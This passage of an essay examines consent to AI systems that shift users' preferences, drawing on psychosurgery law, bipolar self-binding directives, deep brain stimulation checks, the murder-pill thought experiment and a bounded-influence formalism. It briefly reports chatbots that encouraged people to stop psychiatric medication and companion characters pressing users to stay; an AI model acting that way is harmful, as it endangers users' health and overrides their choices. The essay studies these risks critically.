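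Nobody had threatened him, but his release might depend on cooperating, and the hospital decided small things such as whether he could have a lamp in his room or go on a picnic with his family. He said he agreed partly to show the doctors that he was cooperative. The judges called the setting "inherently coercive", even without direct pressure.

In January 1973, while Doe was still in the clinic, a committee member asked whether he would want the surgery if he weren't confined. He said yes, if tests showed it would help. The judges later found his detention unconstitutional and ordered his release, and once he was back in the community he withdrew his consent. This resembles an on/off check, except that the judges removed the pressure of confinement rather than a treatment. The lawsuit had also publicised the dangers of the surgery, so the comparison isn't clean, but the case is still a good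 reason to be careful when someone under pressure says he would have agreed anyway.

The judges ruled out consent only where confinement was combined with a procedure that was dangerous, irreversible and of doubtful benefit. They said that detained patients could consent to accepted brain operations, and that their own answer might change as medical knowledge improved.

Among AI users, people who have to use a system at work come closest to Doe's position, though none are fully in it. Suppose the midnight emailer's employer gives all its staff an assistant that encourages them to care *more* about their jobs. She is formally free to refuse, but her manager would know and also decides her pay, so her signature would be poor evidence that she welcomes the influence. The employer could fix much of this by offering the same assistant without the encouragement and not recording who chose which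 version. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues mention a related obstacle: there may be no alternative of comparable ability. Someone may accept an assistant's influence only because she needs its help with everything else.

When a user depends on a product, the threat of losing it pressures her to consent. If a companion app asks her to accept a more intimate version or lose the character she talks to every night, she will probably accept. But dependence alone doesn't make consent invalid. Patients depend heavily on their doctors, and the Michigan judges rejected the suggestion that no hospital patient can truly consent to an ordinary operation. The developer's best protection is to ask early, before the user has anything to lose by refusing, and to let her keep what she already has if she says no.

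Minors may not be able to judge what they are agreeing to, even if nobody pressures them. Liu and Liu identify adolescents, along with socially isolated people, as especially likely to become attached to a chatbot. Doctors usually ask parents for consent, but the Michigan judges held that a parent or guardian couldn't authorise the experimental surgery for a patient who couldn't authorise it himself. That reasoning doesn't fully apply to a teenager using an app, since parents are generally accepted as an everyday influence on their children's values. But it does suggest that some influences, such as a model built to seek a child's friendship, should stay disabled even if a parent consents.

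### Setting limits for a later self

People with bipolar disorder have episodes of mania or depression, usually with long periods of wellness between them. In one proposed version of a self-binding directive, the patient, while well, works with a clinician she knows and with family or friends to describe how her thinking changes during an episode. They do this so that staff can recognise when she loses capacity and treat her despite her objections.

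In 2017 a research team surveyed people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. *Why have I not been told about this?* (Hindley, Stephenson et al., 2019) reports that 88 percent of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder wanted to plan their care before losing capacity, but 64 percent had not done so. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das et al., 2021) reports that 77 percent thought self-binding was a good idea, 13 percent were undecided and 10 percent were against it.

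They then analysed 565 written explanations. Of those who supported self-binding, 89 percent said that their thinking was distorted when they were unwell. One respondent had already given staff permission to detain them if necessary, and wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Of the 65 who opposed it, about half raised practical problems, such as a directive going out of date, and 40 percent said that their thinking during an episode could still be valid. One of them enjoyed mania and said it moved life on in important ways. Another had a controlling family and feared being committed to a plan forever.

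Only about 6 percent of the mailing list completed the survey, and most of those who gave reasons were white British women. The question also began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea, which may have raised the figure. But many respondents had been in hospital, so they were answering from experience.

A user could write something similar before an AI starts to influence her. The emailer who asks for help might tell the assistant to loosen her attachment to work but leave her friendships and her hope of promotion alone. She might also forbid flattery, limit the chats to twenty minutes a day, and tell it to refuse if she asks it to act as a romantic partner. People with bipolar disorder use advance planning to request treatments as well as to refuse them. *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar*, a systematic review, cites two surveys in which 11 and 17 percent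 had formally requested treatments, while 10 and 6 percent had formally refused them.

However, the main justification for self-binding doesn't apply to AI influence. Most supporters described a clear shift into distorted thinking, followed by recovery. A user whose preferences change over a year remains competent, so nobody can dismiss her later wishes as a symptom.

Smith and Sisti's advice on touch during psychedelic therapy suggests that an AI system should check requests for more influence more carefully than requests for less. If a patient has agreed to let the therapist hold her hand but rejects it during the session, the therapist must stop, even though the drug may have impaired her judgement. If she refused touch beforehand but asks for it in distress, the therapist may be right to agree, but should ideally consult a second therapist immediately.

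An assistant could handle a user's limits in the same way. If she wants less influence than she agreed to, it should comply at once. If she wants to remove a limit, it could show her what she wrote, wait until the next day and have her confirm the change in her account settings. This is a small burden for a competent adult, who can also switch to another app. Giving each limit an expiry date would reduce the risk of following outdated instructions.

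She would also have to trust the company to keep to her limits. Hindley and colleagues found more interest in self-binding among people who trusted mental health services, but they counted people as interested only if they were also willing to draw up a plan with a doctor, which explains some of that link. A company that profits from longer chats has a reason to relax the limits. Written instructions to the model may not be enough either, because users can override them in conversation, as Kirk and colleagues' simulations suggested. Important limits should probably be built into the system, as their internal adjustment was.

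### What stands behind a doctor's request

Several other protections usually already apply when a doctor asks for consent. One is a diagnosis, which lets the doctor and patient weigh a possible personality change against a particular illness and later tell whether the treatment worked. The Michigan judges objected that patients like Doe had no recognised medical syndrome of aggression for doctors to treat. A user who downloads an app out of boredom has no illness to weigh against the change. The emailer who asks for help has at least named a problem, and her goal can partly take the place of a diagnosis.

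Doctors must also put the patient's welfare first. A responsible surgeon doesn't offer every operation a patient might accept, so the patient chooses among options the surgeon has already screened. Liu and Liu say that health chatbots create "relational expectations without duty". The chatbot talks as if it cared for the user, but no person or institution has clearly taken on the obligations normally attached to care. Responsibility is spread among the company that builds the model, the one that deploys it, and sometimes a healthcare provider. Liu and Liu cite case reports in which chatbots encouraged people to stop their psychiatric medication abruptly. OpenAI says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week.

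Outside review is the remaining protection, and Doe's case shows how it can fail. One of the doctors running the experiment had set up both committees that approved it, and it took an outsider, a newspaper and a court to stop the operation. An AI company that appoints its own ethics panel should expect some scepticism for the same reason. Liu and Liu also note that a company can avoid the checks on medical devices by marketing a product as "wellness", even if it does much the same as a device. They want regulators to judge a system by what it enables people to do, and they propose certification, independent safety evaluation and a system for reporting harm. They acknowledge that some of these proposals are untested.

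Without these protections, consent still gives permission, much as it does when a customer orders champagne without asking the price, and it can make the user responsible for her choice. But it gives her little reason to think the change is good for her, because nobody with a duty to her has considered whether it is. A developer that copied only the consent form from medicine could shift the risk onto its users.

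### When the system that asks is persuasive

The doctors' lawyer in the Michigan case argued that a competent doctor can get almost any patient to consent to almost anything. The Wayne County Circuit Court judges didn't accept this for ordinary operations, but the worry fits AI quite well. An assistant may have months of conversations from which to learn how a user likes to be asked for things. A chatbot that can raise more money than professional canvassers might be just as good at getting consent.

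Psychedelic therapists face a similar problem because their patients can be unusually suggestible. *Ethical issues with psychedelic-assisted treatments in psychiatry* collects warnings that patients can pick up therapists' own beliefs, including their views on spirituality, and advice that therapists should be modest about what they know. An AI developer can go further and separate the request for consent from the influence by showing every user the same fixed message outside the chat. The message then can't be tailored to flatter a user or repeated in a different tone. Refusing should take as few taps as agreeing.

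The message also has to come before the user's relationship with the system begins, because Ashton and Franklin worry that a system could influence her meta-preferences before asking for her consent.

Developers could measure how much it matters who asks for consent by randomly assigning some new users to read the fixed message and others to hear the same facts from the chatbot, then comparing how many agree. If many more agree when the chatbot asks, the difference is probably due to persuasion. Developers could also ask for consent to a change that most people would dislike. If nearly everyone accepts that too, their agreement doesn't show what they want.

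### An app whose users chose the change

At least one chatbot has been tested in a large trial in which users chose how they wanted to change. Stieger, Nißen and colleagues set out the plan for this randomised trial, which had a waiting-list comparison, in *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change* (2018), and published the results in 2021. Each user chose one of the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) and whether to raise or lower it. For three months, the chatbot contacted them twice a day through a smartphone app with information, small tasks, feedback and encouragement.

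The trial included 1,523 adults. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?*, a later study using the same coaching, summarises the results. The most popular goals were to become less neurotic (26.7 percent), more conscientious (26.1 percent) and more extraverted (24.6 percent). People who received the coaching reported greater change in the trait they had chosen than those in the comparison group. The researchers took measurements before the coaching, at the end and three months afterwards.

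These users gave better prior consent than almost anyone else in the AI studies. They knew which trait the chatbot would work on and in which direction, and the influence lasted for a limited time. But people who have spent three months trying to become more outgoing may want to believe it worked. People on a waiting list don't have that incentive, so comparing the two groups separates real change from hope less well than the placebo comparison did in the paroxetine trial.

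A later study examined whether people changed more when they recognised their strengths, gained insight into themselves and practised new behaviour. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* separates change in a broad trait from change in its narrower parts. This distinction matters for consent because someone who agreed to become "more extraverted" might become more assertive but no more sociable, when she had wanted only to be more sociable. The paper also explains that the coach begins by making users aware of the gap between how they are and how they want to be. The app may therefore strengthen the wish that led someone to agree to it, although she had that wish before she started.

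The chatbot dates from several years before ChatGPT. The newer experiments with language models, such as the month of friendly chats and the five-minute conversations about morals, tested influence that the participants had not chosen. A language model could offer much more specific goals than the app's five traits, which would suit the woman who wants to stop answering email at midnight. The app's closest option for her would probably be to become less conscientious, but she presumably still wants to be conscientious about other things, such as paying her rent on time.

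## Which checks could continue while an AI system's influence is under way?

Users of the coaching app chose once which trait to change, and the chatbot then coached them on it for three months. A woman who wanted to become more assertive might have had enough by the sixth week, or might by then have wanted more assertiveness than she would once have thought sensible. Asking for her consent only at the start would miss either change. The most detailed proposal for checking a decision while an influence continues comes from the field of brain stimulation, where some patients live with stimulators for years.

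### Asking with the current on and again with it off

Meier and D'Sa distinguish a change in whether a patient has capacity from a change in what she chooses when she has it, and they designed their on/off check to detect both.

One proposal is that if a patient seems to lack capacity, clinicians should switch the device to its other state at least once before concluding that she can't decide. The Dutch patient who chose to live with mania could decide only with the device off. Margaret, a hypothetical patient with epilepsy, needs hers on, because without stimulation her seizures make it hard for her to retain and weigh complicated information.

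Ruth, also invented, has capacity whether her stimulator is on or off. It relieves her Parkinson's symptoms but lowers her mood. When she develops bowel cancer, her surgeons offer her a simpler operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place, and a harder one that would try to remove it. With the stimulator on, she understands both options but finds the risks and long recovery of the harder operation unacceptable. At a second consultation, with it off, she feels more confident about the harder one. She would pass an ordinary capacity assessment both times, and nobody would learn that her answer depended on whether the stimulator was on.

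If the two answers match, Meier and D'Sa see no need to investigate further. If they differ, the surgeons have five options.

They could follow the answer she gives in her usual state, which for Ruth is the pessimistic one, because she will probably live with the result in that state, though doctors may later have to change her settings. They could follow her latest answer, as hospitals generally do now, because she has had the most time to think. That would give her the harder operation. Or they could follow her earliest answer, which is also the pessimistic one, but the law would have to change, since a competent patient can always revise an earlier decision. The rules about the earliest and latest answers depend more on the order of her appointments than on anything about Ruth. If she had happened to attend the first consultation with the device off, each rule would have produced the opposite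 operation.

The two remaining strategies require more work from the surgeons. One is to write down Ruth's reasons word for word in each state, then show her the earlier ones and ask whether she wants to reconsider. This takes a lot of time, and she may not be able to separate the effect of the current from her own thinking. She also has no neutral state in which to compare the two sets of reasons, because the device is always either on or off. The other strategy is to change what they offer until she makes the same choice in both states, perhaps by adding more help during recovery. But surgeons can't redesign an operation at will, and if they narrow the offers too far, she will have nothing left to choose between.

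Meier and D'Sa don't choose among the five, because they would first have to settle which of a person's states is authentic. Showing Ruth her own reasons still seems the best of them. Even without a neutral standpoint, she would learn that her dread of the operation comes and goes with the current, and she could take that into account.

### What would "off" mean for an AI system?

For an AI system, the simplest counterpart is a period without it. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US election in which people who lost access to Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The study shows that researchers can run an off period with ordinary users and detect effects, but the method is blunt. Participants lost their friends' posts, the news and the recommendation software all at once, and they may have become less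 polarised just because they read less news.

A neutral version of the system would be a more precise check. In the second version of the midnight emailer's case, the developer could suspend the assistant's remarks about rest but keep its help with drafting, then ask her after some weeks how she wants it to behave. A neutral version is hard to find, though. In the four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI, people who used the coldest models found them increasingly engaging over the month, so removing the warmth didn't remove all influence.

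Nobody knows how long the off period should last. A stimulator's effects mostly fade within hours, but nobody has measured how long the effects of a month of conversations with an assistant last. Some of them probably won't wear off at all, because a learned preference is stored in the person, who goes on acting on it. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain, and that past investment makes them persist even with a failing course of action. By the end of the year, the emailer may have turned down a promotion and joined an evening class. Those choices would give her new reasons to prefer a quieter life, and those reasons would remain after the remarks stop.

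When Ruth gives the same answer in both states, her surgeons can be fairly confident that the current isn't producing it. But when the emailer gives the same answer after a month without the remarks, either they never affected her or they affected her permanently. To tell which, the developer would need a record of what she wanted before she started, or a comparison with similar users who never received the remarks. A different answer in the off period is more informative, but it can also mislead. A man in his first week without a nightly companion may say he wants it back no matter what, and that could reflect the pain of stopping more than his considered view.

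Meier and D'Sa think the check could work with short-acting drugs such as methylphenidate, which doctors prescribe for attention disorders. For practical reasons, they rule it out for treatments with longer-lasting effects, such as electroconvulsive therapy. They also caution against the check when a stimulator treats a psychiatric disorder, because switching it off could cause extreme distress or endanger the patient. A developer should be just as careful with someone who relies on a chatbot to get through a crisis.

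A competent patient may refuse the check and still decide on her own treatment, and users should have the same right. Otherwise a company could alter a user's AI companion for a month against her wishes and justify it as protecting her autonomy.

### Gandhi and the murder pill

Repeat consent means the developer asks again every few months, without switching anything off. Its main weakness is that each new answer comes from someone the influence has already changed. A thought experiment in Scott Alexander's blog post *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) shows how much damage this can do.

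Suppose someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die. They then offer him the same amount to take a pill that would reduce his reluctance to murder by only 1 percent. He reasons that he would still hardly hurt anyone and could give the money to charity, so he accepts, and they repeat the offer.

Suppose Gandhi is always comfortable with becoming up to five points less reluctant than he currently is. Before taking any pills, he therefore plans to take five and stop at 95. The table shows what happens if he decides again after each pill.

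| Pills taken | Reluctance left | Money received | Lowest level he now accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $0 | 95 |
| 1 | 99 | $1 million | 94 |
| 5 | 95 | $5 million | 90 |
| 10 | 90 | $10 million | 85 |
| 50 | 50 | $50 million | 45 |
| 95 | 5 | $95 million | 0 |

Gandhi's plan to stop at 95 is already less likely to hold after the first pill. By the fifth, he finds his original self somewhat self-righteous, and after 100 pills he has $100 million and no longer objects to murder.

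Each of those hundred consents meets the usual conditions. Gandhi is competent, nobody pressures him, and he knows exactly what the pill does, which is better information than most patients get. The procedure fails because each request covers only the next pill, and nobody asks whether Gandhi as he was at the start would accept the combined effect of all hundred.

Gandhi could avoid this by refusing the first pill if he foresees that it will lead to a hundred. But then he gives up a million dollars, and whatever good he could do with it, to avoid a change that almost nobody would notice. Alexander suggests fixing a limit in advance. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills or, if he doesn't trust himself, give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas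 Schelling's idea that people can settle on a particular point because it stands out.

In his other example, he sits down to play *Civilization*, intending to go to bed at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem harmless. They seem just as harmless at 12:10, and so on until sunrise. Midnight works as a limit partly because it is a round number that he chose early in the evening. Similarly, a user who sets a daily limit before her first chat with an AI is in a better position than one who decides each time whether to send one more message.

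The fence frustrates Gandhi at 95 percent, who is competent, sincerely wants another pill, and would gladly move the fence to 90. Shaw and colleagues report that some writers on brain stimulation call for respecting both the person before the operation and the person after it. A fence gives priority to the earlier person, but it restricts the later one less than most self-binding does. It stops other people from changing Gandhi further, and doesn't force him back to 100 or punish him for thinking murder less terrible than he used to. If an AI company agrees to a similar fence, the limit binds the company and leaves the user free to think what she likes and to change in other ways.

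A limit on an AI system's influence should also allow for ordinary growth. People legitimately become very different over twenty years through steps they approved one at a time, and hardly anyone would want their 18-year-old self to be able to veto those changes. This is a good reason to limit one system's influence over a stated period rather than a person's total change.

To guard against gradual drift, each time a user renews her consent, a developer could show her what she wrote at the beginning and ask how far she thinks she has moved from it, as well as whether she wants to continue. She would still be answering as the changed person, but she would at least be comparing herself with the start instead of with last month.

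### A budget for influence

The murder pill example unrealistically assumes that everyone knows how much each dose does. Kanwal and Tran try to provide such a measure for AI systems with their "bounded influence" constraint, which would limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences in total, and how quickly.

They compare the user's expected preferences under the system's policy, π, with her expected preferences under a baseline policy, π₀, such as one that intervenes as little as possible. If θ_t stands for her preferences at step t and d for some measure of distance, the gap at that step is

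> Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

where E means the average over the ways things might turn out. A policy is acceptable only if

> Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step.

B is the budget for the whole period up to step T, and δ_max is meant to control speed. Measuring from the baseline stops Gandhi's slide because the baseline Gandhi takes no pills and stays at 100. With δ_max set at 5, the sixth pill fails the check, even if the 95 percent Gandhi wants it.

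A worked example shows that the formula doesn't quite do what Kanwal and Tran intend. Suppose the emailer's attachment to her job, scored out of 100, would have stayed at 80 without the assistant. Suppose also that δ_max is 12, B is 150, and time is measured in months.

- If the assistant lowers her score by one point a month for a year, the gap reaches 12 and the running total is 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78.
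- If it takes off all 12 points in the first month and holds her there, the gap is 12 throughout and the total after a year is 144.

Both policies pass. The total counts the faster change more heavily, but δ_max allows that change because δ_max limits how far she may be from the baseline at any moment, and she could move that far overnight. A limit on speed would have to compare each month's distance from the baseline with the previous month's.

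The total also keeps growing after she has stopped changing. If the gradual version holds her at 68 after the first year, it adds 12 to the total every month. The total reaches 150 in month 18 and exceeds the budget in month 19, seven months after she stopped changing. Any lasting change, even one she asked for, would eventually exceed any budget unless the designers stop counting at some date.

Averaging can also hide large changes. Suppose a policy is equally likely to raise or lower her score by 20. Her expected score is still 80, so the gap is zero and the policy passes, even though her score is certain to move by 20. Designers could fix this by averaging the size of the shift instead of the preferences.

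These flaws look repairable, and Kanwal and Tran call their formalism a sketch. Measurement is the larger problem. Nobody can observe θ_t directly, so the system has to infer it from what the user does and writes. Kanwal and Tran suggest that designers could instead compare how people would act in a fixed situation. A developer might ask the emailer every month what she would do about a message from her manager at 11 pm. But Kanwal and Tran also review research showing that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people favour a medical treatment when told its survival rate but not when told the equivalent death rate. Answering the same question every month could make the emailer think harder about late-night email.

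If a woman spends a year using an assistant, no one can observe how she would have changed that year without it. A randomised comparison group could estimate the assistant's average effect on people like her, and a developer could use it to check whether a product exceeds a limit across its users. It couldn't reliably show that a particular woman had exceeded her own limit.

The choice of baseline also depends on the setting. For a teaching system, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline, because a tutor is supposed to change what pupils care about. They leave the values of B and δ_max open, and prior consent could help set them. The emailer who asked for help could set the budget by saying how much change she wants, and could also say which parts of her life the assistant should leave alone.

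### When the device adjusts itself

A conventional brain stimulator delivers the current a doctor has set until the doctor changes it. In February 2025, Medtronic (2025) announced US approval of a system for Parkinson's disease that adjusts the current itself in response to the patient's brain activity. This system is the closest medical parallel to an AI system that adapts to its user, because its software changes the treatment between appointments without anyone approving each change.

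The software tracks the strength of beta waves, a brain rhythm that weakens when a patient's medication starts working and strengthens as the medication wears off. According to *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, one mode reacts quickly to long bursts of this rhythm, which researchers have linked to symptoms. The other adjusts more slowly, as the medication takes effect and wears off, and aims to keep the rhythm within a range. According to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, the slower mode uses an upper and a lower bound to guide the current.

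The evidence that adaptive stimulation works better than a constant current is promising but limited. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a review, finds that some studies show better control of movement, others show no difference, and most have been short. The main trial of the commercial system enrolled 68 people, 30 of whom took part in a randomised comparison of the two modes.

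Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020) interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all of whom worked on adaptive deep brain stimulation, for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*. Seventy-four percent named informed consent and patient understanding as a pressing concern. One researcher doubted that patients could fully consent to automatic adjustments, because "it's almost as though the intervention is changing at each time point". Patients are probably unaware of most of these changes.

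One interviewee suggested a device that, if it detected involuntary movements, would alert the patient that it was about to turn itself down and let her override it. In some trials, patients already have a controller that lets them switch back to conventional stimulation at any time. Muñoz and colleagues also recommend counselling before and after the operation, discussing early on when the doctor may step in, and having the patient choose a caregiver to help if something seems wrong.

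Several interviewees were wary of giving patients full control. The electrodes used for OCD stimulate the reward system, so a patient might turn up the current because it feels good. The same worry applies to a user who can make her AI companion as affectionate as she likes.

The software can also misread a patient. An interviewee imagined a device that mistakes a man's high spirits at a family wedding for the start of mania and turns down the current, so his depression returns during the party. An AI assistant that has learned to discourage late work could make a similar mistake with a woman who is staying up to finish something she loves.

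In *Five questions every neurosurgeon should ask before implanting an AI-enabled neural device*, Tavallaii, Di Ieva and DeGaetano describe a patient who is doing well after his operation. The manufacturer has since updated his implant's software twice, so it no longer runs the version on his consent form. They want consent forms to treat the device and its algorithm separately. AI developers replace their models far more often, and users who agreed to one version usually learn about the next from an announcement, if at all.

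A patient can't approve thousands of adjustments one by one, and alerts for all of them would soon become unbearable. But she can agree to a purpose, a range of adjustment and a way to opt out. A doctor sets limits on the electrical current, the software adjusts it within those limits, and the patient can return to a constant setting. An AI developer could similarly set limits on, for example, how friendly the system is, how often it starts a conversation and which habits it may encourage. The developer would ask users again before letting the system go outside those limits or installing a new model that behaves differently.

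Limits on an AI system's behaviour avoid the hardest part of the bounded-influence constraint, because a developer can measure its own system's behaviour much more easily than a user's preferences. They are also less exact, since two people can become attached to very different degrees after talking to an equally friendly chatbot, just as the same electrical current can leave one patient calm and make another manic.

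The adaptive trials also offer a good way to ask for repeat consent. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, eight patients spent two weeks each on constant and adaptive stimulation, rated their symptoms at home, and then chose between the two. Six stayed on the adaptive setting, although only three had clearly improved in both well-being and movement. The patients knew which setting they were on, so hope for the new technology may have influenced both their ratings and their choices. Still, they had experienced both settings before choosing. An AI developer could likewise let users try a personalised assistant and a fixed one, but would have to warn them that two weeks may be too short for attachment to show.

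### Someone else's view

A user may not notice how she has changed, and the AI system may not either. Leuenberger points out in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* that an AI companion knows only what its user chooses to share. It can't watch how she behaves or talk to anyone else about her, and because companions are usually agreeable, they tend to confirm her view of herself. If a companion asks its user whether she has changed, her answer will mostly reflect what she already believes.

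Reports from people who know the user could catch what both of them miss. After brain stimulation, relatives sometimes noticed thoughtlessness or impulsiveness that the patients didn't see in themselves. At the start, a user could name a friend, write down what she would hate to lose, and agree that the friend will answer a few questions about it after six months. The friend might notice that the user no longer calls, while the user might say she has been busy.

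A friend could report on how the user is changing while the AI system's influence is under way, but only if she agrees. Meier and D'Sa point out that a competent patient must consent before doctors involve a relative, and that the relative becomes another influence on the decision. A friend who misses how available she used to be at work might report her new contentment as a problem. His report is therefore evidence that she has changed, but she should judge whether the change is bad. Ideally, his answers would go to her and not to the company, which has no need to know what her friends think of her.

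This safeguard is likely to be weakest for the people who need it most. Leuenberger describes the shame and stigma that people in close relationships with AI companions often face, so many may not want a friend to know about the relationship. Loneliness also draws people to AI companions, and a very lonely user may have nobody to name.

### Follow-up

Tavallaii and colleagues worry more about a failure that nobody notices than about a device that stops working. If the software's readings slowly drift from the patient's real condition, he may get a little worse each month without his or his surgeon's knowledge. They think that before implanting a device, a surgeon should know what monitoring would catch this drift, who is responsible for the monitoring, and what happens if the drift occurs.

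Few AI developers could answer those questions about preference shifts. They monitor whether the system runs, whether people keep using it and whether they like its answers. All three measures could look good while users become more attached than they wanted to be. The four-week trial found a milder form of this, with attachment growing as enjoyment fell.

Useful follow-up would continue after the influence stops. The coaching researchers measured their users again three months after the programme ended, so this is possible, at least with people who have agreed to take part in a study. A company could invite a random sample of former users to answer the same questions they answered when they joined. People who left unhappy may ignore the invitation, so the company should report how many replied. Ideally, an outside body would choose the questions, because a company that profits from users'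 attachment can easily describe it as loyalty.

### Leaving, and losing access

Consent normally includes the power to withdraw it. But according to Meier and D'Sa, effects of brain stimulation that are reversible at first may become permanent or only partly reversible after a long time, and researchers don't know how long that would take. They argue that doctors should tell a patient if continuing will gradually limit her ability to go back. The equivalent for an AI system would be to warn a user that she can stop at any time but may keep the desires she developed while using it.

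Stopping can also hurt. Doctors often reduce an antidepressant gradually to limit withdrawal symptoms, and a developer could similarly make an AI companion less intimate in steps. The steering method from the four-week trial makes this technically possible, but nobody seems to have tested whether it makes leaving easier. Users should still be able to stop at once. If a user says she wants to stop, the system shouldn't use a gradual reduction as a reason to keep her for another month, or have the character plead with her.

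Sometimes the company ends the relationship or changes it beyond recognition. The companion app Replika passed 40 million users in 2025. Leuenberger writes that its maker, Luka, upset many users with updates that altered their chatbot's "personality", and that some called the experience heartbreaking. Her account shows that a software change can feel like a bereavement to someone who never agreed to it, though it doesn't show how many users felt this way or for how long. She adds that human friendships also change and end, but in a working friendship both people have something invested.

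Patients with implants have had the same problem. Tavallaii and colleagues mention people who lost support for their Argus II retinal implants after the programme ended, and patients with spinal cord stimulators whose manufacturer, Nuvectra, collapsed in 2019. Some of the researchers Muñoz and colleagues interviewed worried about participants who want to keep adaptive stimulation after a trial but can't afford to maintain the device. One team planned to give its participants rechargeable conventional stimulators so they would at least keep a simpler form of the treatment for some years.

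A companion app could make a similar commitment before anyone signs up. It could promise to give notice of major changes, keep the old version running for a fixed time, and let users export their conversations. No company can promise to keep an old model forever, since it costs money to run and may have safety faults that need fixing. New users should hear about this limit on the first day, because the possibility of losing the companion without any say is material information for someone about to become attached to it.
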